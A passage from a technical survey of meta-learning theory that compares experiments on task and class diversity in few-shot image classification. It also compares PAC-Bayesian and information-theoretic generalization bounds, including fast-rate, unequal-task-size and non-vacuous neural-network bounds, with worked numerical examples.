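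The mismatch is also fairly easy to correct. After training a network with five images per class, they kept only 60 directions in its feature space, chosen for high variance between classes and low variance within them. Accuracy rose to 50.2%, 68.3% and 73.3% when testing with one, five and ten images per class, which was higher than the matched network each time. They call training with a random number of images mediocre, but in this table it beats the matched network at one and five images and is only 0.2 points behind at ten.

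### Fewer tasks, or fewer classes

Three other groups reduced the variety of the training tasks and came to conflicting conclusions. Setlur, Li and Smith (2020), in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*, and Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, concluded that much of the variety is unnecessary. Yao, Zhang and Finn (2021), in *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation*, treated a shortage of tasks as the main bottleneck. The results are easier to reconcile once we look at what each group removed. All the rows below are for prototypical networks on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, which normally draw on 64 training classes with 600 images each:

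| Experiment | What was reduced | What remained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues, large network | Support images per class, 600 to 5 | All classes and query images | +1.0 points |
| Setlur and colleagues, small network | The same | The same | −2.3 points |
| Kumar and colleagues, one batch | Sets of five classes, 7.6 million to 32 | About 59 classes, all their images | −1.2 points |
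| Kumar and colleagues, one task | Sets of five classes, 7.6 million to 1 | 5 classes, all their images | −10.7 points |
| Yao and colleagues | Classes, 64 to 12 | All images of those 12 | −10.8 points |

Setlur and colleagues picked five images per class before training and used only those as support images. The query images still came from the whole dataset, so the method saves no labels. With the larger network, fixing the support images gave a higher loss on the training tasks but a lower loss on new tasks, so the generalisation gap was smaller. They tested several explanations and found none fully convincing.

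In the one-batch experiment, Kumar and colleagues drew a single batch of tasks and repeated it throughout training, with fresh images of the same classes each time. A batch of 32 random five-class tasks includes, on average, about 59 of the 64 classes, so the network still saw nearly the whole dataset, not the "tiny fragment" that Kumar and colleagues describe when they question whether more tasks are needed. One of their six methods, CNAPs, used batches of only 16 tasks, which would cover about 47 classes, and it lost the most accuracy (3.6 points). When they repeated a single task, the network saw only five classes, and all six methods lost at least 8 points.

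Yao and colleagues' 12 classes can form 792 different five-class tasks, about 25 times as many as in the repeated batch, yet accuracy fell from 47.1% to 36.3%. The number of distinct class combinations is therefore a poor proxy for n on this benchmark. The number of classes tracks the results much better, which supports the doubt about counting MAML's original training run as 120,000 tasks.

One result from Kumar and colleagues doesn't fit this account. On sine curves with five points each, MAML trained on one repeated curve had a mean squared error of 0.79 on new curves, compared with 0.94 after training on many. They call how well single-task training does on regression astonishing. A single curve contains no information about how curves vary, and none of the bounds explains the result.

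They also tried increasing the variety by choosing classes that were as dissimilar as possible. This raised their measure of diversity more than twelvefold on Omniglot but did not consistently improve accuracy there or on miniImageNet. That is less surprising, because the new tasks still had randomly chosen classes, so the training tasks no longer came from the same environment as the new ones.

When more classes are not available, Yao and colleagues create artificial ones by blending the images or features of a class from one task with those of a class from another. This raised the accuracy of prototypical networks with one image per class by 5.1 points when there were 12 training classes, and by 1.1 points with all 64. The blended tasks are not new draws from the environment, so they do not increase n in a bound. Their bound has the a/√n + b/√m form, apart from a logarithm, and blending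 acts in it as a penalty that restricts the predictors the learner can choose.

None of these experiments shows whether a fixed number of labels is better used on more classes or on more images per class. When Yao and colleagues cut the number of classes from 64 to 12, they also cut the number of images from 38,400 to 7,200, so having fewer images may explain some of the lost accuracy. Cioba and colleagues did fix the number of labels, but all their image tasks reused the same 64 classes, so adding tasks never added a new class. Later experiments on transformers avoid the problem by generating each task independently.

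## 2021 to 2026, bounds that shrink faster

Most of the bounds so far shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks or examples, so halving the gap takes four times as many. From 2021 onwards, theorists proved bounds with terms of order 1/n and 1/m, which halve when n or m doubles. Most of these bounds help only when the training error is low, and adding tasks without adding examples per task can't reduce them below a limit that depends on how far each task's posterior moves from the prior.

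### The binary KL function

The square root in the single-task bound comes from measuring the distance between training error and true error by their squared difference. The binary KL function is a sharper measure. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q|p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q as the training error and p as the true error, the single-task bound becomes

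kl(training error | true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ))/m

To turn this into an error rate, we take the largest p for which kl(q|p) is at most b. This is the inverse, kl⁻¹(q|b), and a computer can easily find it by trial and error. In the earlier single-task example, this form gave 0.25, while the square root gave 0.41.

If the training error is zero, kl(0|p) is −log(1 − p), and its inverse is 1 − e^(−b), slightly less than b. Since b is a complexity divided by m, the gap shrinks like 1/m. At a higher training error q, the gap is close to √(2q(1 − q)b) for small b, so it shrinks like 1/√m. The gap shrinks faster at zero training error because the number of errors varies less when errors are rare. A predictor with a true error of 20% makes 20 errors in 100 examples, give or take 4, whereas one with a true error of 1% makes 1, give or take 1.

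| Complexity divided by m (b) | Gap at 0% training error | Gap at 2% | Gap at 20% | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.131 | 0.210 | 0.224 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

The last column follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q|p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which gives the same bound on the gap at any training error. With ten times as many examples, the gap shrinks about tenfold in the first column of gaps but only about threefold at 20% training error.

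### A recipe with a free choice of distance

Rezazadeh showed that most PAC-Bayesian bounds for meta-learning come from one recipe:

1. Choose a convex function that measures the distance between expected and observed error, one for the environment-level gap and one for the task-level gap.
2. Bound each function's average under the posterior by a KL divergence plus a term averaged over the prior.
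3. Apply Markov's inequality to the prior terms to get a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Solve for the transfer risk.

Measuring the task-level and environment-level gaps by squared differences gives Amit and Meir's 2018 bound, and measuring them by plain differences gives the bound in *PACOH*. A 2021 bound by Liu and colleagues uses the binary KL function for the task-level gap and a squared difference for the environment-level gap.

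Rezazadeh also derived two new bounds. With D again for the hyper-posterior's divergence and d for the average per-task divergence, the first puts everything under a single root:

gap ≤ √[ (1/(n − 1) + 1/(2(m − 1))) · (2D + d + log(m√n/δ)) ]

The second is a fast-rate bound. Its complexity terms are (D + log(2/δ))/n and (D + d + log(2n/δ))/m, each multiplied by a constant of at least 2. The bound multiplies the training error by a constant above 1.

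On the running example (n = 1,000, m = 25, D = 20, d = 2, zero training error, 95% confidence), the single-root bound is 1.06 and the fast-rate bound is about 3.0. Both are vacuous, and the fast-rate bound is worse. Like the 2018 proof, the fast-rate proof treats each task separately, so the full 20 nats for learning the prior are added to every task's term. The numerator of that term is then 32.6 nats, and dividing it by only 25 examples gives a ratio above 1, so dropping the square root makes it larger.

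### Pooling the examples of all tasks

The 2014 bound had avoided this problem by pooling all nm examples and counting D only once. Combining pooling with the binary KL function was difficult because the standard proof assumes identically distributed errors, but examples from different tasks have different error rates.

Guan and Lu (2022), in *Fast-Rate PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning*, get round this with a lemma about coin flips. Replacing independent quantities between 0 and 1 with flips of one coin that has the same average never lowers the expected value of a convex function of their average. A mixture of tasks is therefore no harder to bound than a single task with the average error rate. In the extreme case, where the predictor is always right on half the tasks and always wrong on the others, the overall error doesn't vary.

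They apply the resulting theorem twice, with n observations for the environment-level gap and nm for the task-level gap. After simplification, their kl-bound is

transfer risk ≤ r + √[ (D + log(2√n/δ))/(2n) ] + √(2rξ/(nm)) + 2ξ/(nm)

where r is the empirical multi-task risk and ξ = D + nd + log(2√(nm)/δ). Their other bound, which they name after Olivier Catoni, removes both roots. For constants C₁ and C₂ above 1, fixed in advance, and with a = C/(C − 1) for each,

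transfer risk ≤ a₁a₂ · log C₁ · log C₂ · r + a₁(D + log(2/δ))/n + a₁a₂ · log C₁ · (D + nd + log(2/δ))/(nm)

Guan and Lu describe the task-level rate as 1/(nm), but only D and the logarithm keep nm as their denominator. The term also includes nd, the sum of n divergences with average d. Dividing nd by nm leaves d/m, which doesn't shrink as n grows if d is fixed.

They extended the kl-bound to tasks that share data by multiplying the complexity terms by the fractional chromatic number. This is roughly the number of groups the examples must be split into so that those within each group are independent, and it is at least the number of times any one example recurs. In Finn and colleagues' miniImageNet run, 120,000 tasks with 100 images each drew on 38,400 distinct images, so each image appeared about 312 times on average. The effective number of examples is therefore at most 38,400, while posteriors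 at 2 nats per task would total 240,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous by a wide margin.

### The floor as tasks are added

How much of the improvement comes from pooling, and how much from the binary KL function? A joint square-root bound, which pools the examples but keeps the root, separates the two. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, state one for a fixed set of tasks. With equal task sizes it is

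average true error ≤ average training error + √[ (D + nd + log(4nm/δ) + 1)/(2nm) ]

This gives 0.20 on the running example. The environment-level root adds 0.12, for a total of 0.32. The 2014 bound gives 1.18 and the 2018 bound gives 0.99.

Guan and Lu's simplified kl-bound gives 0.28. If we instead invert the binary KL function numerically at both steps, the result is 0.16. The Catoni-style bound also gives 0.16 with C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 100, but each percentage point of training error then adds 6.4 points to the bound. With C₂ = 2, the bound is 0.27, and each point adds only 1.9.

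With the two divergences and m held fixed, the bounds change with n as follows:

| Training tasks (n) | Joint square-root bound | kl-bound, inverted numerically |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.582 | 0.413 |
| 1,000 | 0.320 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 | 0.238 | 0.099 |
| 100,000 | 0.212 | 0.084 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0.077 |

The floors in the last row are √(d/(2m)) and 1 − e^(−d/m). They come from fitting each new task's own 25 examples and would remain even if the environment were known perfectly. Doubling m to 50 lowers them to 0.141 and 0.039 if d stays at 2 nats. A better prior that reduced d would also lower them.

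The advantage of the kl-bound depends heavily on zero training error. With a training error of 20%, its gap on the running example is 0.30, hardly better than the 0.32 of the joint square-root bound. Even with zero training error, the environment-level step doesn't fully reach the fast rate. In that step, the error that the learner may still have on fresh examples of the training tasks takes the place of q. This error can be up to 0.078 in the running example, so part of the square root in n remains.

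The same applies to learners that are scored on separate query examples and have no task-level gap. With one observation per task, the square-root bound gave a gap of 0.12. The binary KL function lowers this to 0.03 if the query error is zero, but leaves it at 0.12 for a learner with a query error of 37%, like MAML on miniImageNet.

### Faster bounds as training objectives

Guan and Lu trained networks on ten shuffled-pixel tasks with 200 swaps, following Amit and Meir's set-up. Training on the Catoni-style bound gave an error of 1.89% on new tasks, compared with 1.95% for the 2018 bound and 2.59% for their own kl-bound, so a tighter rate did not reliably lead to a better learner. Training on the 2014 bound gave 2.63%, whereas Amit and Meir had measured 74.9%. Guan and Lu used a bounded version of the cross-entropy loss, and other implementation details may also have differed, so the form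 of the 2014 bound may not be the only cause of the earlier failure.

In Rezazadeh's experiments, with five training tasks of 8,000 images, the single-root bound was the best training objective. Training with it gave an error on new tasks of 9.4% for shuffled pixels and 3.1% for shuffled labels, compared with 31.4% and 7.95% for the 2018 bound. The fast-rate bound did better than the 2018 bound on shuffled pixels (25.2%) but worse on shuffled labels (9.8%). Rezazadeh suspects that the single root helps because it makes the optimisation problem simpler, with the divergences entering linearly.

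### Why learning the prior can cost only 1/n

The fast rates so far depend on low errors. *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) proved a 1/n rate for learning the prior, however noisy the tasks are. It bounds a different quantity, the excess risk, defined as the learner's expected error minus the lowest error that any available predictor could achieve on each task.

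For a single task, the excess risk shrinks like 1/m under Bernstein's condition and generally like 1/√m without it. The condition requires the average squared difference between a predictor's loss and the best predictor's loss to be at most a constant times the difference between their errors, so a predictor with close to the best error must also behave almost like the best predictor on individual examples. Noisy labels can break this condition. If 51% of the labels are "yes", whatever the input, then always answering "yes" has an error of 49% and always answering "no" has an error of 51%. Their errors differ by only 2 percentage points, but they disagree on every example.

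Riou and colleagues show that the corresponding condition always holds for priors, provided that each task uses its Gibbs posterior. That is the posterior Q with the lowest penalised training error, meaning its training error plus KL(Q‖P)/(αm), where α is a positive constant. The score of a prior P on a task is this lowest value, and it has a closed form:

score of P = −(1/(αm)) · log( average of exp(−αm · training error of h) over h drawn from P )

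The logarithm matters because it lets a mixture of priors score far below the average of their scores. Suppose that αm = 25 and two kinds of task are equally common. Prior A scores 0 on the first kind and 1 on the second, and prior B does the reverse, so both average 0.5. A prior that mixes A and B in equal parts scores (log 2)/25, or about 0.03, on both kinds. Choosing at random between two predictors brings no such gain, because the expected error is the average of their errors.

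The proof makes this general:

1. If two priors have very different scores on a task, the mixture's score is well below the average of the two.
2. Let one of the two be the best possible prior. Averaged over tasks, the mixture can't beat it.
3. A prior that is nearly as good as the best one on average must therefore have similar scores to it on most tasks.

For losses between 0 and 1, the constant in the condition is 8e, or about 22, and it doesn't depend on m. Learning the prior then adds a term of order D/n to the bound, on top of each task's own term, which may still shrink only like 1/√m.

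The constants are large, however. For tasks without Bernstein's condition, the theorem's term for learning the prior is about 45 · D/n, which is 0.91 on the running example, while the usual square-root term, √(D/(2n)), is 0.10. The faster-shrinking term is smaller only above roughly 83,000 tasks. The bound also can't be used to certify a particular run, because its right-hand side involves unknown true errors. It applies to exact Gibbs posteriors, which are usually impossible to compute for neural networks, and Riou and colleagues leave open when practical approximations would be good enough.

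### A 1/n rate for squared error

In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) study a network that takes a whole dataset as input and estimates the parameter that generated it. Each training task is a simulated dataset of m examples with its true parameter. Once trained, the network estimates parameters for new datasets without changing its weights.

Under squared error, the best rule is the posterior mean, the average of the parameter given the data. The excess risk of any other rule equals its mean squared distance from the posterior mean. A Bernstein-type condition then holds automatically for bounded outputs, because a rule whose risk is close to the minimum must also give estimates similar to the posterior mean.

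Li and Yang bound the network's mean squared distance from the maximum-likelihood estimate, the standard classical method. For a network with W trainable weights, the term that depends on the number of tasks is proportional to

(W · ((log m)² + log(en)) + log(3/δ))/n

This is a 1/n rate, apart from a logarithm. Three further terms cover how well the network can approximate the rule, how far the posterior mean is from the maximum-likelihood estimate (of order 1/m²), and how well the optimisation worked.

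In this setting, tasks with more examples (larger m) require more tasks. The classical estimate has a squared error of order 1/m, so a network must keep its extra error below that to match it. For sufficiently smooth models, Li and Yang show that about m · (log m)^(p + 5) tasks suffice, where p is the number of parameters plus the number of dimensions in each observation. They call this nearly linear in m, but with p = 2 and m = 100, the expression is about 4.4 million before its unspecified constant is included. It may be feasible to simulate that many tasks, but not to have people label them.

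### Bounds on the average gap

Another family of bounds replaces the KL divergence with the mutual information between the training data and the learner's output. This is the average KL divergence of the output's distribution given the data from its distribution averaged over all possible datasets. That averaged distribution is the ideal PAC-Bayesian prior, but no one can compute it exactly because it depends on the unknown environment.

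These bounds usually apply to the expected gap, averaged over all possible draws of the training tasks and their examples, whereas a PAC-Bayesian bound holds for the particular training set drawn, with probability 1 − δ. This matters when a learner fails rarely but badly. If the gap is 0.8 in one run out of 20 and zero in the rest, the expected gap is only 0.04, but a bound with 99% confidence must be at least 0.8.

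Jose and Simeone's 2020 bound adds a term for tasks to a term for examples, and shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√m. For errors between 0 and 1, with 20 nats of information about the training tasks and 2 nats per task about its examples, it comes to √(20/2,000) + √(2/50), or 0.30. The joint square-root bound gave 0.32 for the same numbers, so requiring 95% confidence raises the bound by only 0.02 in this example.

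Later bounds treat both levels in a single step. Hellström and Durisi (2022) derive a bound by supposing that there are twice as many tasks and examples as the learner gets, and that coin flips decide which ones it trains on. The information term then measures how much the learner's losses reveal about the coin flips. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer coin flips. For n tasks with m examples each, it needs n + m instead of n + nm. It gives a rate of 1/√(nm) for most of its bounds, and 1/(nm) for some when the training error is zero.

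A rate of 1/√(nm) seems to imply that 25 times as many examples per task are as good as 25 times as many tasks. A simple environment shows that this can't hold in general. In each task, all examples have the same label, "yes" or "no", and a fair coin decides which. Further examples from a task are then just copies of the first. Consider a learner that doesn't adapt and gives the majority label of the training tasks as its answer everywhere:

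- Its error on new tasks is 50%.
- Its training error is slightly lower, because it picked the majority. With 1,000 tasks, it is 48.7% on average.
- The expected gap is about 0.40/√n, or 0.013, whatever the value of m.

Suppose a bound has the form √(I/(2nm)), where I is the information in the learner's output. The output is a single yes or no, so I is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. For n = 1,000 and m = 25, the formula gives at most 0.004, less than a third of the true gap. Covering the gap would require a value of I of at least 0.32m nats, or 8 nats at m = 25. Any valid bound of this form must either rest on assumptions that exclude such environments or have an information term that grows in proportion to m.

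When information is measured separately for each example, the majority label carries about 0.32/n nats about any one of them. Over nm examples this adds up to 0.32m nats, exactly the amount needed to account for the gap. One of the bounds of Wen and colleagues uses this measure, so the factor of m cancels and the gap shrinks only with the number of tasks.

Adapting to each task also adds to the total information. If each task's predictor contains 2 nats of information about its own examples, the total over n tasks is about 2n. Dividing by nm leaves 2/m, the same floor as in the PAC-Bayesian bounds. The stated rate of 1/√(nm) therefore applies only if the total information stays fixed as n and m grow.

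### Tasks of different sizes

All the fast-rate bounds above assume that every training task has the same number of examples. In real collections the numbers usually differ, and Zakerinia and Lampert show that the pooled proof then fails. If every task counts equally, an example from a task of 5 counts 199 times as much as one from a task of 995, but the proof's comparison with coin flips needs all examples to have equal weight. Without equal weights, the usual proof can only treat every task as if it were as small as the smallest one.

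They avoid the problem by keeping a separate binary KL term for each task. For tasks of sizes mᵢ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sum of mᵢ · kl(training error on task i | true error on task i) ≤ D + nd + log(1/δ) + sum of log(2√mᵢ)

This is one constraint on n unknown true errors. The guarantee is the largest average error that satisfies the constraint, and a computer searches for it. Extra examples in one task now tighten the constraint on that task even if the other tasks still have few examples.

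The sum of logarithms loosens the bound considerably when each task has few examples. At m = 25 it adds 2.3 nats per task, more than the 2 nats for the posterior, and raises the bound on the running example from 0.16 to 0.26. A Catoni-style version avoids these logarithms but needs a constant fixed in advance for each task. With zero training error and large constants, its bound on the same example is again 0.16.

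When tasks have different numbers of examples, one must also choose what to average over. Zakerinia and Lampert call a guarantee task-centric if every task counts equally, and sample-centric if tasks count in proportion to their number of examples. A company that trains one model per customer and wants each customer to be satisfied needs a task-centric guarantee. A sample-centric guarantee is more suitable if the tasks are products, the examples are sales, and the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall.

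To see how much this matters, take 500 tasks with 5 examples each and 500 with 995 each. The divergences, zero training error and confidence are those of the running example. The bounds on the average error for these 1,000 tasks, without the environment-level step, are:

| Average | Form of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over tasks | Joint square root, with the harmonic mean of the sizes | 0.32 |
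| Over tasks | Fast rate, every task treated as the smallest | 0.33 |
| Over tasks | Binary KL for each task | 0.43 |
| Over tasks | Catoni-style, large constants | 0.28 |
| Over examples | Binary KL of the pooled error | 0.004 |

The value of 0.28 corresponds to a worst case with an error of 55% on every small task and none on the large ones. The value of 0.004 is far lower because the small tasks hold only 0.5% of the examples, but it still allows an error of about 80% on each of them. A sample-centric bound can therefore be very low even when it barely limits the error on the tasks with the fewest examples, which are the focus of few-shot learning.

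For new tasks, Zakerinia and Lampert invert the binary KL function a second time, at the environment level. The sample-centric version weights each future task by its size divided by the largest possible size, so the resulting value isn't an ordinary error rate.

They tested the bounds for fixed sets of tasks on linear classifiers for 953 tasks, each with between 102 and 22,530 examples. The bound based on the smallest task was always much looser than the square-root bound. Their task-centric fast-rate bound was about as tight as the square-root bound on the original data. It became tighter when they made the tasks easier by adding a small multiple of the label to the inputs, which lowered the training error. The sample-centric fast-rate bound was tighter than the square-root bound even on the original data.

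## 2024 to 2025, guarantees with informative numbers for neural networks

The bounds in the running example are low because the example assumes small KL divergences. For Gaussian distributions over a network's weights, the KL divergence is a sum over all the weights, so it tends to grow with the size of the network. If training moves every weight by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, each weight adds 0.005 nats. The total is 109 nats for the convolutional network of 21,840 weights in the MNIST experiments, and about 27,600 nats for an image transformer with 5.5 million weights. Both are well above the 42 nats that make the single-task bound vacuous with 25 examples. The transformer would need about 13,800 examples per task for the bound to stop being vacuous.

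*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds computed on the weights of large language models are also often vacuous for the amount of data available. Even when only the prompt is chosen, the bound's complexity term can be too large if the prior gives every prompt equal probability. For a single 20-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, that term is 216 nats.

Overly large complexity terms also harm training. When Zakerinia and colleagues trained networks on shuffled-label tasks of 600 images, the networks trained with two of the earlier bounds had errors of about 90% on new tasks, no better than guessing. Training had mostly reduced the complexity terms, and the networks had not learned to classify the images. Zakerinia and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how Amit and Meir's code computed KL divergences. Later papers had inherited the mistake, so some older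 results may be slightly off.

### Learning an algorithm in place of a prior

Most earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds assume one fixed learning algorithm, which training on other tasks can influence only through its prior. Zakerinia and colleagues let the meta-learner choose a distribution over whole algorithms. Let G be the KL divergence of this distribution from one fixed before seeing any tasks. D and d are the divergence of the hyper-posterior and the average divergence per task, as before. With probability at least 1 − δ,

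transfer risk ≤ empirical multi-task risk + √[ (G + log(4√n/δ)) / (2n) ] + √[ (G + D + nd + log(8nm/δ) + 1) / (2nm) ]

The proof pools all nm examples, as in the 2014 proof, but applies the pooled inequality for every whole number λ up to 4nm instead of fixing one λ in advance. This adds a logarithmic term to the bound.

D now appears only in the pooled term. Each algorithm can have its own hyper-posterior, which is used only to measure how similar the algorithm's outputs are across the training tasks. It plays no part in learning new tasks. Suppose a meta-learner picks one of ten algorithms, so G is at most 2.3 nats, but D is 10,000 nats. With n = 1,000, m = 25 and d = 2, the bound on the gap is 0.56. If D were in the environment-level term, it alone would add more than 2 to the bound.

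The theorem covers several kinds of meta-learner that the prior-based bounds did not:

- hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network
- learned feature extractors
- learned optimisers and learned settings for an optimiser
- mixtures of these, or of quite different methods such as decision trees and support vector machines

If the algorithms differ only in their priors, the bound covers the older setting and gives 0.32 on the running example, the same value as the joint square-root bound.

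This broadens the scope but doesn't solve the problem of network size. In the MNIST experiments, the distribution over algorithms is a Gaussian over two sets of means and variances for all the weights. By the paper's formula, the Gaussian's width alone makes G about 960,000 nats, which makes the environment-level term about 220 with ten training tasks. The paper's informative values come from linear classifiers with two weights.

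The bound does better as a guarantee for one given task, where the learned prior is fixed and G no longer matters. Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) computed it this way in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*. On MNIST tasks with 200 swapped pixels and 2,000 examples per new task, it gave 0.108, compared with 0.240 for the 2014 bound, 0.161 for the 2018 bound and 0.128 for Guan and Lu's Catoni-style bound. On tasks that required telling two digits apart, it gave 0.684, while the older three gave 0.767, more than 1,000 and 1.132, respectively.

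These values need some caution. The paper also lists an average divergence of 160 nats for the 200-pixel tasks. With 2,000 examples, this divergence alone should add about 0.2 to the training error, but the whole bound is 0.108.

### Passing each dataset through a bottleneck

Leblanc and colleagues propose a way to make network size irrelevant. Their hypernetwork takes a task's support set and outputs the weights of a classifier. An encoder compresses the support set into a short description, and a decoder turns that description into weights. Training adjusts both to lower the classifier's error on the query sets of the training tasks.

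The decoder is fixed before a new task arrives, so the new examples can influence the classifier only through the description. The bound therefore includes a complexity penalty for the description but not for the classifier's weights, which number more than 78,000 in even the smallest MNIST classifier tested.

In the PAC-Bayesian version, the description is a list of numbers, μ. The posterior is a Gaussian of width 1 around μ, and the prior is the same Gaussian around zero, so their divergence is ‖μ‖²/2. If 128 numbers are each about 0.5 in size, that is 16 nats. For a new task with k examples, the bound is

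kl(training error | true error) ≤ (‖μ‖²/2 + log(2√k/δ))/k

where kl is the binary KL function. This limits the average error of classifiers decoded from noisy copies of μ. Larger numbers stand out better from the noise but cost more.

In the sample-compression version, the encoder picks c of the k examples and may add a message of b bits, and the decoder receives only these. The other k − c examples act as a test set, but the bound needs a correction because the encoder also used them to make its choice. The correction divides δ by the number of possible descriptions, C(k, c) · 2^b, where C(k, c) is the number of ways to pick c examples out of k. The bound is the largest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer on the remaining examples would still have probability at least δ/(C(k, c) · 2^b).

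When k = 25, with three chosen examples, no message and no mistakes on the other 22, the bound is 0.39. If the decoder always received the first three examples, this would be an ordinary held-out test and the bound would be 0.13. The bound is higher in the first case because it has to allow for a free choice among 2,300 triples.

A third version combines chosen examples with a noisy list of numbers. In the main experiments, tuning set the number of chosen examples to zero, so it was identical to the PAC-Bayesian version.

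They tested the method on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. For MNIST, the 56 training tasks used only the digits 2 to 9, and each of the 34 new tasks involved a 0 or a 1, so the new tasks did not come from the training distribution. A guarantee for a single task still holds, because the hypernetwork was not trained on that task's examples.

With one chosen example and a 64-bit message, the bound on digit pairs was 0.280 and the error on new tasks was 15.5%. The description is about 52 nats long, which is short enough for an informative bound with 2,000 examples but not with 25. At k = 25, the bound would be 0.88 even with no mistakes.

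The method failed on shuffled labels. After training on 30 tasks of 1,000 images, its error on new tasks of 100 images was 79%, compared with 2.3% for Amit and Meir's method. The bottleneck is probably wide enough in principle, since 22 bits can specify any of the roughly 3.6 million ways to relabel ten digits. Leblanc and colleagues suspect that their encoder, which averages the features of all the examples, is too weak to identify the relabelling.

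### Sharing a random subspace

The third approach reduces the number of quantities that training can change. Earlier work had found that a network can often learn a task well when training adjusts only a few hundred numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to all the weights. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, extend this idea to many tasks in three steps:

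1. Learn r directions in weight space that all tasks share. Each direction comes from s learned numbers, expanded by a fixed random matrix.
2. For each task, learn r coefficients, which state how far to move along each direction.
3. Add the resulting combination to the same starting weights.

The n tasks together need rs + rn numbers, or r + rs/n per task. This has the same form as Baxter's a + b/n. On MNIST tasks with 200 shuffled pixels, r = 10 and s = 65 were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. If r and s stay the same, the cost per task changes with n as follows:

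| Training tasks (n) | Numbers per task |
|---|---|
| 10 | 75 |
| 30 (the experiment) | 32 |
| 100 | 16.5 |
| No limit | 10 |

Learning each of these tasks separately took 400 numbers. In practice, r and s may have to grow with the number of tasks, n, to cover a wider variety of tasks. When Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert increased n from 10 to 100, with 600 images per task, the amount of numbers needed per task fell clearly for both shuffled pixels and shuffled labels. The reduction depends on how much the tasks have in common. With 30 tasks, it was smallest for shuffled labels, from 300 numbers per task to 167.

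To get a bound, they round all these numbers to a small set of values and store them in a compressed file of B bits. A file format of this kind acts as a prior that gives a model of length B a weight of 2^(−B), so each bit costs log 2, or 0.69 nats. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error on the n tasks ≤ average training error + √[ (B · log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2nm) ]

A second version uses the binary KL function and gives somewhat lower values. Compressing the coefficients of all tasks together also helps. In one example with 60 tasks, joint compression took 18.7 bits per task, compared with 43.2 when each task had its own file. Earlier bounds can't include this saving because they add up a separate divergence for each task.

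The bound no longer increases with the size of the network. On tasks with three CIFAR10 classes each, it was 0.280 for a transformer with 5.5 million weights and 0.527 for a convolutional network with 121,000, though the transformer had the advantage of being pretrained on ImageNet. For all eight combinations of dataset and network, the bound was below the error of uniform guessing.

This guarantee covers only the training tasks and doesn't assume that they come from a common environment. For a single new task, the shared directions are already fixed, so only the task's coefficients and a few extra random directions, included in case the shared ones are not enough, add to the bound's complexity term. On shuffled pixels, this gave a bound of 0.151, compared with 0.604 for learning from scratch. On shuffled labels, the bound fell only from 0.581 to 0.497.

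None of these tasks is few-shot, since the smallest have about 450 examples. On shuffled pixels, the coefficients took about 17 bits (11.7 nats) per task. If they still took 17 bits with 25 examples per task, the bound could not fall below 0.37, no matter how many tasks shared the bits that encode the directions.

### The values side by side

The errors for the shared subspace are training errors, because the paper lists no test errors next to its bounds. All other errors are on new tasks. The MNIST tasks with pixel swaps have ten classes. "Pairs" refers to tasks that require telling two classes apart.

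| Method | Data | n | m | Guarantee covers | Bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned algorithm | MNIST, 200 pixels swapped | 10 | 60,000 | One given new task | 0.108 | 2.6% |
| Learned algorithm | MNIST pairs | 56 | 2,000 | One given new task | 0.684 | 35.1% |
| Learned algorithm | CIFAR100 pairs | 100 | 1,200 | One given new task | 0.953 | 28.1% |
| Bottleneck, examples and message | MNIST, 200 pixels swapped | 10 | 60,000 | One given new task | 0.091 | 7.5% |
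| Bottleneck, PAC-Bayesian | MNIST pairs | 56 | 2,000 | One given new task | 0.597 | 15.0% |
| Bottleneck, examples and message | MNIST pairs | 56 | 2,000 | One given new task | 0.280 | 15.5% |
| Bottleneck, examples and message | CIFAR100 pairs | 100 | 1,200 | One given new task | 0.745 | 30.5% |
| Bottleneck, examples only | CIFAR100 pairs | 100 | 1,200 | One given new task | 0.600 | 37.4% |
| Shared subspace | MNIST, 200 pixels shuffled | 30 | 2,000 | Training tasks | 0.196 | 10.1% |
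| Shared subspace, transformer | CIFAR10, 3 classes per task | 30 | 1,248 | Training tasks | 0.280 | 10.6% |
| Shared subspace, transformer | CIFAR100, 10 classes per task | 30 | 1,250 | Training tasks | 0.658 | 27.4% |

The theorem on learned algorithms also covers new tasks on average, but the values in the table do not. With ten training tasks, the theorem's environment-level term is at least 0.53 at 95% confidence, even if G is zero. Zakerinia and Lampert later obtained about 0.27 and 0.59 for the transformer on similar CIFAR tasks of unequal sizes.

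A lower bound doesn't always mean a lower error. On the 200-pixel tasks, the bottleneck had the lower bound but almost three times the error. Leblanc and colleagues also tried a hypernetwork whose bottleneck carried no information, so that every task got the same classifier. Its bound was 0.092 and its error 8.7%, which suggests that the working bottleneck adapted very little. On CIFAR100 pairs, this fixed classifier had an error of 51% and the lowest bound, 0.544, so none of the bounds there guaranteed better accuracy than guessing.

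### Comparison with a held-out test

Whether these guarantees are better than the ones we could get by setting some data aside depends on what the guarantee has to cover.

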